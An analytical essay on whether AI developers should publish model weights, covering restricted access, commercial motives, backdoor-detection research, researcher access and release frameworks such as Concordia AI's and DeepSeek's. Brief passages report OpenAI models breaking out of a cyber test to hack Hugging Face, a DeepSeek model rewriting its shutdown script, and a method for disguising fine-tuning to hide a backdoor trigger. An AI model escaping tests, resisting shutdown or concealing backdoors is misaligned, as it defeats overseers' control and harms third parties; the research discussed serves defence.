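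The statement doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. A test that treats open and closed models alike also may not affect them equally. A closed model can pass because of the classifiers around it, as Fable 5.1 does under Anthropic's own rules, but testers would have to account for how an attacker could alter an open-weight model. If failing blocks publication, the test would work much like a ban on open weights above some level of ability. This is consistent with Anthropic's denial, since less dangerous models could still be released, but it helps explain why supporters of open weights were not reassured.

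### Restricted access in practice

Closed developers have applied the argument most strictly to hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the general public, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). It gave access to a group of companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim is to give defenders a head start and lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Tarre's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (2026) reports that about 40 more organisations that maintain critical software could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to 100 million dollars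 in usage credits.

The company later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the bottleneck had by then shifted from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching the large numbers that such models find. A head start helps only as far as maintainers can keep up with those repairs.

Nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic offered a model of this class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that did part of the restricted list's job. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, each with fewer blocks than ordinary customers face. Anthropic still monitors approved users for misuse, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the version current in November, requires the company to keep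 customers' data for 30 days by default for this purpose.

OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra, but restricted certain functions instead of the whole model. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had built a complete attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack ran commands on the computer.

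OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but to limit its use for advanced cyber work to a small group of "alpha testers", then give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for the classifiers and later account reviews to catch.

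Anthropic and OpenAI have both widened access as their safeguards improved, but only within services they control. This widening fits the "until" in the argument's conclusion. Seger and colleagues also allow for a developer to publish a once-dangerous model after society's defences have caught up. Neither Anthropic's verification programmes nor OpenAI's plan for Astra includes that step.

### The charge of commercial motive

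Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and a free model of similar quality threatens that business. Axios reports that when Anthropic did not sign Huang's letter, critics including David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused it of using safety arguments to protect its sales. Restricted access can also be good for business. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

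Amodei replies that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, and that he opposes one. His opposition is some evidence that he isn't acting out of self-interest, since Anthropic would have gained from a ban. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* adds that he has warned about his own models, and that the warnings helped prompt a US ban on them. Some other defenders of keeping capable models closed have no such model to sell. Bengio and Russell are academics, and most of Seger's co-authors worked at universities or research institutes.

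These replies answer the claim that safety is only a pretext, but they don't remove Anthropic's conflict of interest, because the controls on chips and distillation that Amodei supports would also hold back its rivals. Signing the letter would not have settled the matter either. OpenAI signed it and, The Decoder notes, is still said to be lobbying against open weights.

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A company's conflict of interest matters more when the public has to take its word for the evidence. Outsiders can test Kimi K3 in any way they like, but developers control their access to Mythos and to Astra's full cyber functions. Government testers such as CAISI reduce this problem, and mandatory tests by a body the companies don't control would reduce it further.

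Caution may also harm people other than the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face's servers. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face tried to use a commercial closed model, probably Claude Fable 5, to respond to the attack, but its guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Verification programmes should make such cases rarer, but a victim that has not applied in advance may still lack access when it needs it.

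### Concentration of power

If the most capable models stay closed, a few companies decide who may use them and on what terms. In his opening remarks at the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley called a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI "the true nightmare". In a statement to the Senate, venture investor Martin Casado ranked policies that let a few large corporations dictate AI's future "among the most dangerous risks for the American people".

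Seger and colleagues reply that open weights spread power less than people suppose. Release widens participation and shares out some of the profit, because anyone can adapt a published model without paying its developer. But very few organisations can afford to train the next leading model, and those that can may absorb outside developers' best ideas for free. Release also gives the general public almost no say in how companies or governments use AI. Seger and colleagues look instead to regulation, citizens' assemblies and company boards that answer to the public to provide that say.

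*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports a related argument that Amodei made in August 2026. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power but attributed this to scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve as developers spend more on them. He thinks open weights concentrate power slightly less but mainly shift it to whoever has the most chips. He would rather have the leading companies constrained by institutions, including one modelled on FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers.

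The hardware costs of Kimi K3 support part of this reply, since only organisations with a substantial budget can run it. But far more organisations can run it than can train a comparable model, and no supplier can cut off their access. Customers of Fable 5, by contrast, lost access when Anthropic suspended it in June 2026.

The institutions that Amodei and Seger's group favour are mostly still proposals, and companies already decide who gets access. There was no outside body to apply to when Anthropic chose the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview, many of them among the world's largest technology firms. Anthropic has since expanded access and opened an application process, but it still sets the criteria. The independent body that Seger and colleagues proposed for researchers in 2023 would meet part of this objection if it also covered security teams and could overrule a developer's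 refusal.

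## The case for releasing weights

Supporters of open weights think anyone should be able to download a capable model, rather than a company or an independent body deciding who may use it. Most of them accept that a developer cannot take back a release. But they argue that AI becomes safer when many people can test a model and use it to defend themselves, and that a developer's controls mainly restrict its honest customers. They also see control of AI by a few companies as a danger in itself.

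### From the 2024 advice to the 2026 letter

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that critics should judge open models by the risk they add beyond that of existing technology, but found too little research to say how large that added risk was. Casper and colleagues still cite the paper for the view that its size is unclear. According to a summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and to act as their capabilities grew.

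The NTIA's advice was about the models of its time, so someone who wants restrictions today can accept it and still argue that Kimi K3 has changed the facts. Since then, American officials have considered limits on Chinese open-weight models, while Congress has worked on a bill to promote American ones and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill had advanced by September 2026, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

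The best-known case for release is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Jensen Huang promoted on 24 July 2026 and Microsoft published. Much of it is about business, arguing that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, the signers write that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

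The signers also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still consider prohibition the wrong response, and ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want distillation treated as an ordinary technique and unlawful copying addressed through targeted legal measures.

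By admitting these risks, the signers accept their opponents' premise that release is permanent. But they name no level of capability at which a developer should keep its weights private, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works for harms that start small and grow, but it works poorly for biological weapons, because nobody could withdraw the model once the harm had been demonstrated. Amodei's objection to the letter is somewhat overstated, because he rejects the claim that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, and the signers did not use that word.

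The letter had 25 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The 235 include Amazon, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google, which signed late, still depend on selling closed models. They could sign without contradiction because the letter does not commit signers to publish anything. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the leading labs do not release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

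The charge of commercial motive also applies to those who favor releasing weights. Forlini (2026) observes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, that the coding company Replit wants cheaper models to build on, and that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. These interests make the number of signatures weak evidence for the claims about safety, though they do not refute the signers' arguments.

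### Inspection by outsiders

Anyone who holds the weights can check a developer's claims without asking permission. Concordia AI and Z.AI write in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that outside researchers can look for bugs, biases and differences between what a developer claims and how its model behaves. Regulators and civil society groups can do the same. The developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who examines the model or stop them from publishing.

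Supporters often compare open-weight models with open-source software. Mazin Gilbert, who directs a Linux Foundation body for AI agents, told Cybernews in *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, which makes it possible to fix them. The comparison works better for finding faults than for fixing them. A programmer can read source code, correct the faulty line and send the correction to users. Testers have to find a model's faults by experiment, because nobody can read them directly from trillions of weights. The repair may require more training, and downloaded copies keep the fault until their operators replace them.

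### Research on a model's internals

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, identify three obstacles to research on closed models. The developer may change or retire the model, so nobody can repeat an experiment. The user sees the output of a whole system, including filters and hidden instructions, and cannot tell which part produced it. The service may also withhold information the researcher needs, such as the probability of each possible next token. As an example of the first obstacle, they cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers. OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over three months in 2023 shifted the results by as much as 60%. Neither GPT-3.5 version in that comparison is still available.

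The table summarises their conclusions about what each kind of access allows.

| Research aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some behaviour is possible | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Enough only if the version stays fixed and available | Enough |
| Compare models | Enough only if researchers can also separate the model from the system around it | Enough |
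| Explain behaviour by studying outputs | Enough only if the service also supplies the missing information | Enough |
| Explain behaviour by studying internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may also require training data or code |

Research on backdoors shows why the last row matters for safety. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. A tester who can only send prompts would have to guess the phrase. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of tampering in the weights instead. They studied LoRA adapters, small files that store the change Δ*W* made by fine-tuning in compressed form. For each of four types of weight matrix, they calculated five statistics describing the structure of Δ*W*, giving 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier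 trained on these numbers separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy on adapters it had not seen, for three families of small models.

That method detects a backdoor but does not reveal the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also recovered part of the trigger, again without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. Khilar also found that an attacker can defeat the method by keeping the fine-tuning out of the part of the network that the method reads and filling that part with disguising changes. This reduced the recovery rate to 0 out of 16. In the eight models disguised with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

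Other research needs the values that a network computes while it runs, called activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that became misaligned through fine-tuning. The researchers took 50 pairs of responses, each with one misaligned and one aligned response. At every layer, they averaged the activations over each response, subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one, and took the mean of these differences over all 50 pairs. This gave them a direction associated with misalignment at each layer, which they used to trace where the behaviour comes from. They warn that the direction may also reflect differences in content or style. Researchers cannot do this calculation through a service that returns only text.

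All three studies needed internal access, but the two backdoor studies used models with at most about three billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the size of Kimi K3. Khilar's study included GPT-2-medium, from 2019. The three studies are good evidence that research benefits from having some open-weight models. To justify publishing a model with dangerous capabilities on these grounds, a supporter would have to show that researchers cannot learn the same things from weaker models. That may be true of behaviour that appears only in very capable models. Poisoned adapters are also a threat largely because people exchange them on open platforms, so some of this research addresses a problem that openness creates.

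### Researcher access to closed models

Closed developers could meet much of the need by giving researchers deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune. A developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights.

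Through such an interface, researchers could calculate the misalignment directions in a closed model if the developer returned activations and allowed them to fine-tune the model to produce the misaligned versions. For the backdoor scans, the developer could run the researchers' code on its own servers and return the results. Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves, protected computing environments where outsiders can analyse a model without being able to copy it. These probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

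Developers offer much less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited", and developers decide whether outside evaluators get even ordinary access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better access could replace open weights for selected evaluators, provided the developer also kept old versions available. It would do little for students no company has selected, or for critics a company would rather exclude.

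### Private data and lasting access

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its data to anyone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for uses including sensitive data analysis and regulated work. This privacy conflicts with controlled deployment, because a developer has to see its customers' requests to watch for misuse. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Claude Mythos 5.2 exists for that purpose. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to refuse such terms even if it trusts Anthropic's intentions.

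Nobody can switch off a private copy either. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, argued in the Wall Street Journal that buyers everywhere had learned from the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 that the most capable AI on the market "has a shutdown switch" (quoted in Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences*).

Only organisations that can run a model themselves get the full benefit of open weights. A customer of a hosted open-weight model still shares its data with the host. Having a copy of one version does not guarantee access to the next. As the Manhattan Institute points out, American companies release open weights voluntarily and irregularly, so other businesses cannot base their plans on these releases.

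### The spread of power

Elizabeth Seger, who now works at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, was the lead author of the 2023 paper that recommended holding back some highly capable models. She told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, also recognises that some models might concentrate large amounts of power if their developers keep them closed, while others might enable serious misuse if released.

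Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, separates this concern from an older argument about freedom. In *Open Language Models* (2026), he states the concern as "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?" People who argue from freedom ask why anyone should get to control such powerful technology at all. Their argument comes from the free software movement, which holds that users should control their own computing. Evidence about misuse cannot settle that argument alone, because people can accept the evidence and still disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety.

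How much power open weights spread is less certain. Krikorian (2026) says in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. He argues that power is moving from the model to the "harness", the software around it that determines what an application can access, remember and do. He also argues that the large labs are closing off this layer. If he is right, publishing weights will not be enough to prevent power from concentrating.

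*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that the strongest open-weight models come mostly from China. A business that leaves an American service may therefore depend on a few Chinese developers for improvements, but it does gain bargaining power. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

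### Single points of failure

When many people rely on one service, a single failure can affect them all at once. Signers of the July letter warn that putting advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia launched three days later, makes the same argument about cyber defence. Nvidia's launch statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions in the July attack. But the alliance also says "the world needs both closed and open models".

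The failure may come from a political decision instead of a technical fault. Krikorian complains in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that in one evening in June, officials disabled a system that millions relied on, acting on verbal evidence, with no published threshold and no way to contest the decision. Clear rules and a right of appeal would address much of that complaint without the release of any weights.

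The programmer who writes as antirez also argues that one insider could leak a closed model, perhaps before anyone had finished testing it. But a developer can reduce that risk with better security, whereas publishing the weights guarantees that they are available.

Releasing a model's weights prevents any one party from shutting it off for everyone, but it can leave users with a common weakness. If thousands of operators run the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use that flaw against all of them. Users are better protected if they can turn to several independently trained models, whether open or closed.

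### Krikorian's objection to revocation

Krikorian's article of 31 July rejects the idea that a developer makes people safer by keeping the power to cut off access. "Revocation is not a feature of the model, it is in the API contract," he writes. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model, so cutting it off affects only customers. Krikorian argues that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Many of the companies that publish the strongest open weights are beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

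Krikorian is right that a developer can revoke only the access it provides. Whether dangerous people need that access depends on what else they can get. Suppose an attacker wants to break into a company's network. If Kimi K3 is good enough for the job, an attacker who loses a Claude account can run it on rented chips instead. If only Claude Mythos or GPT-6 Astra can do the job, the attacker has to get past the developer's checks or steal the weights, so revocation matters a great deal. Some of the people Amodei fears have been customers. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes hackers and fraudsters who used its models until the company stopped them.

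The alternative also has to be free of similar controls. In his earlier article, Krikorian pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI can ban attackers too, so GPT-5.5 is a weak alternative for them. The open-weight models he mentioned, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, are better examples, though he conceded that they did not prove that open-weight models match Mythos. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. During such a gap, revoking access can still deny attackers the newest capabilities. Krikorian accepted that export controls can provide "friction and time", which he thought "worth something".

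He also argues that the harness matters more than the model, since one developer can build a nurse-advice line and another a telephone scam with the same weights. Controls in the harness can keep an honest company's product within bounds, but a fraudster who holds the weights will build a harness without those controls.

The objection best supports publishing a model when equally capable weights are already public, because withholding another copy then does little to hinder attackers. It does not justify the first open release at a new level of dangerous capability, because that release would let attackers download such a model for the first time.

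## The case for deciding model by model

The general arguments on either side don't settle whether a developer should release a particular model, and some people think no general rule can. They want developers to test every capable model for dangerous abilities and to publish the weights only if the results leave a margin of safety. The margin has to be wider than for a hosted model, because the developer cannot control the model once its weights are published.

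Advocates of closed models already accept part of this view. Seger and colleagues would hold back only some highly capable models, and Amodei asks for the same tests of open and closed ones. Neither settles which results should stop a release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026, sets out a procedure for deciding. The procedure applies only to models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier, so it doesn't cover most open-weight models. Z.AI publishes its own models' weights, so it has an interest in a procedure that those models can pass.

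### How the framework sets thresholds

The procedure has six stages, in which the developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the results, reduces the remaining risk and assigns responsibility for what happens after release. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already described these stages for frontier models in general. For the open-weight version, Concordia AI and Z.AI replaced the steps that assume the developer controls the model.

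To identify the risks, the developer asks what publishing the weights would make worse. Besides the loss of monitoring and the removal of safeguards, the risks include unlabelled AI content. A hosted service can mark its text and images as AI-generated, but the operator of a private copy can leave the mark out, which helps people who spread faked pictures or propaganda. The risks also include accidents, because a flaw in a model that many products depend on can make them all fail together. Concordia AI and Z.AI leave loss of control off their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

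A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions. The developer sets both kinds of threshold by assessing four dimensions together.

| Dimension | What the developer assesses | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, for what purpose and under what oversight | Settings range from hospitals to unregulated private projects, and the developer cannot enforce any conditions |
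| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including attackers, human error and faults in the model | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once, and other people's fine-tuning can add new faults |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | The relevant level is the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Resilience may rise, because defenders can run and adapt the model themselves |

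A model crosses a threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together create more exposure than society can absorb. The same weights could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next, for example if companies that make DNA to order start screening every request. Concordia AI and Z.AI give no formula for combining the three dimensions and call for a holistic judgment.

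They argue that the triggers should be set lower for open release than for hosted models, partly because of how testers measure capability. A developer can judge a hosted model as customers will use it, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place, but it has to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version someone could make from it. That version may score much higher than the model as released.

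The range of users also matters. The framework distinguishes ordinary users who rely on ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. A hosted service can exclude some of these people, but anyone can download published weights, and the least skilled can use versions that more skilled users have already stripped of safeguards.

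A developer can allow for what tampering might add by lowering the trigger for the model as released, or it can tamper with the model and measure the result. It could easily do both and count the effect of tampering twice. If it measures the tampered model, it should lower the trigger only to reflect the wider range of users and settings.

### From test results to a decision

Analysis starts before training, when the developer estimates the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Research cited in the framework found that this gap widens as models grow, so the decision to build a larger model also affects risk.

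Before release, testers attack the weights as a hostile user would. They retrain the model for harmful purposes (as OpenAI did with gpt-oss), edit its weights directly, or merge it with other models. Testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, while tampering gives a better estimate of how dangerous it could become. Testers also compare the model with existing models and tools to find its marginal risk. A model that surpasses the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while a simplified evaluation is enough for a model well below them.

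The developer then assigns the model to one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have stripped or retrained, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer can host the model, admit vetted researchers or release it in stages.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends the release. If this becomes clear only after publication, defences elsewhere have to deal with the danger.

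Open and closed releases differ most in the yellow zone. The usual measures there, such as identity checks and filters, depend on the developer controlling the model. The table lists the measures Concordia AI and Z.AI substitute for them.

| Measure that needs developer control | Substitute | What the substitute cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users | Checks by download sites, hosting services and companies that build on the model | Stop people from passing on private copies |
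| Filters on requests and answers | Dangerous material left out of the training data, training that is hard to undo, and filters supplied with the weights | Stop attackers from giving the model the missing information or switching the filters off |
| Monitoring of use | Monitoring of altered versions that people publish, signs of abuse on similar hosted models, and shared incident warnings | Reveal private use |
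| Records that tie an output to an account | Watermarks in outputs and "fingerprints" that identify altered copies | Survive a determined effort to remove them |
| Tests of the product as customers use it | Simulated tampering and audits with full access to the weights | Cover methods that nobody has thought of |
| Rollback and withdrawal | Staged release beforehand and wider social defences afterwards | Recall a copy |
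| One company's risk committee | Similar committees at hosts and at companies that adapt the model | Settle who is responsible for harm from an altered version |

The best substitutes take effect before the developer publishes anything. Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that monitoring after release is still underdeveloped, and no measure in the table can replace a recall.

### A hypothetical release

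Suppose a company wants to publish Heron, an invented model with a trillion weights, but worries that people could use it for hacking or for help with biological weapons. The company has a test for each kind of misuse, scored from 0 to 100, and sets its thresholds before seeing any results. The numbers are invented because the framework supplies none.

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Heron as released | 10 | 5 |
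| Heron with its refusals trained away | 40 | 20 |
| Heron after a professional team has retrained it and added software tools | 55 | 25 |
| Best existing open-weight model, altered in the same way | 45 | 30 |
| Yellow line for a hosted model | 60 | 45 |
| Yellow line for open weights | 50 | 35 |
| Red line | 70 | 60 |

In biology, the altered Heron is in the green zone because it stays below the yellow line for open weights and scores lower than a model people can already download. In hacking it scores 55, which would be acceptable for a hosted model but is above the line of 50 for open weights and ten points higher than anything already public. Heron as a whole is therefore in the yellow zone, and the company cannot yet publish it.

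More refusal training would not help, because the testers reached 55 by removing the refusals. Retraining Heron from scratch without material on attacks might help, but it would be slow and expensive. The company instead offers Heron as a hosted service and gives vetted security teams early access. Over three months, the teams use it to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The company then repeats the hacking test on a network with the repairs installed, and the altered Heron scores 47. The company publishes the weights, the test results and an optional filter.

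The delay changed the decision only because defenders used it to make fixes, and the new score is realistic only if most organisations install them. The outcome also depended on where the company set its yellow line. It would have published Heron on the first day if the line had been at 60, and it would still be waiting if the line had been at 45.

### Tiers, stages and schedules

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer may open a model further only after showing that it is safe to do so. Release would require credible evidence that somebody can effectively reduce the risks. This can be stricter than a test of marginal risk, because a model that is no more dangerous than those already public adds little risk, yet its developer may have no evidence that anybody can effectively reduce the risks it poses.

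Casper and colleagues favour staged access before full release, and Z.AI tried a version of this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. The company cited the model's potential for misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access through its hosted service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Staged release reveals faults in ordinary use better than it predicts tampering. Users of a hosted model cannot retrain it in private, so a trial period without incidents is weak evidence of what attackers will do with their own copy. The developer still has to run the tampering tests itself or give auditors enough access to run them.

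The Manhattan Institute has proposed releasing older models on a schedule. Businesses could plan around scheduled releases, unlike irregular ones, and developers would lose less revenue by publishing a model they had already replaced. But age is a poor measure of danger. Claude Fable 5.1, which has reached the CB-1 level for chemical and biological weapons, will be just as capable in two years. Releasing it then might add little risk if other open-weight models had caught up or defences had improved. It would be safer to schedule a test and use the result to decide whether to release the weights.

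### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek adopted its own version of model-by-model release on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but approval to host a model will not count as approval to publish it. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) quotes a line from the document saying that the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it. Concordia AI and Z.AI make the same point in nearly the same words.

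DeepSeek rates each model separately, on a three-level scale, for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it does not use an overall benchmark ranking, since a model can trail the leading models overall and still be dangerous in one area.

| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
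|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but short of the leading closed ones | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, a test without the hosted service's safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | As a rule no publication, unless the red-line analysis documents a sufficient margin of safety and the committee approves |

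Inc. Russia reports that if an L3 model lacks the margin, DeepSeek can delay it, substitute another version or limit some of its abilities. The company might still offer the model through its own service. The policy does not single out any existing or planned model for closure.

If the leading closed models scored 80 in hacking, the altered Heron would be L2 in that area and L1 in biology, so DeepSeek's rules would also hold it back for further checks. But the two methods can disagree, because DeepSeek assigns its levels by comparison with other models. Suppose a rival publishes weights that score 75 in hacking, above the red line in the example. A new model that scores 72 would then be L1 and could be released under standard procedures. This makes sense if a second model with a similar dangerous ability adds little risk, but that model might be cheaper to run or easier to adapt. Concordia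 AI and Z.AI also warn that small increases across successive releases can add up to a large one. Starting from 45, five releases that each add five points would reach the red line at 70. DeepSeek's red-line analysis should catch this at L2 if its red lines stay fixed as competing models improve.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the test without safeguards as a central part of the policy. Testers switch off the filters on DeepSeek's servers and assess the model again in all four areas. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. Those safeguards do not come with the weights, so the result fits poorly with Concordia AI's decision to leave loss of control out of its framework.

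Switching off the filters is still a milder test than tampering, because the model keeps its trained refusals. In the Heron example, testing without filters would give a score close to 10, while a professional attacker could reach 55. DeepSeek would need to retrain its models for harmful tasks to find out what people could do with the weights.

### Alibaba's closed flagship

Two and a half weeks before DeepSeek published its policy, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, its most capable model, as a hosted service only. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had published the weights of earlier flagships. The new model has 2.4 trillion weights, nearly as many as Kimi K3. Alibaba promised in its press release, quoted in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, that smaller open-weight models from the series would follow "soon". On 4 December it released the weights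 of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which, going by its name, has about 35 billion weights, roughly a seventieth as many as the flagship.

A careful developer whose strongest model falls in the yellow zone might keep it hosted and publish a smaller one. But Alibaba's own safety claims do not explain why it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. According to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026), the company says it removed material on offensive hacking from the training data and kept material on finding and repairing flaws. Data filtering is one of the few safety measures that releasing the weights does not immediately undo. Alibaba also says its internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could greatly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. If these claims are true, Qwen4-Max is a better candidate for publication than many models whose weights are already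 public.

A decision to withhold weights is weak evidence that a developer found its model dangerous, because other motives are at least as plausible. Alibaba charges for access to Qwen4-Max, and rival hosts could sell the same model if the weights were public. Politics may also play a part. In October the Chinese government proposed new export controls on AI, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) took this as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models if it wished.

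Other Chinese developers have limited what their models can do. Tencent restricted the cybersecurity training of its Hy4 model to defensive work, and Moonshot said in October that it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, a Vietnamese news report. Such measures could move a model from the yellow zone to the green zone if they withstand tampering.

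### Who sets the thresholds and who checks the developer

The company that wants to release a model usually decides how much danger is too much. DeepSeek states no numerical limits. It says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. Expert judgment may be unavoidable for harms that have never happened. But a developer that sets no numbers in advance can change its standard after seeing the results, and commercial pressure to release will tend to loosen it.

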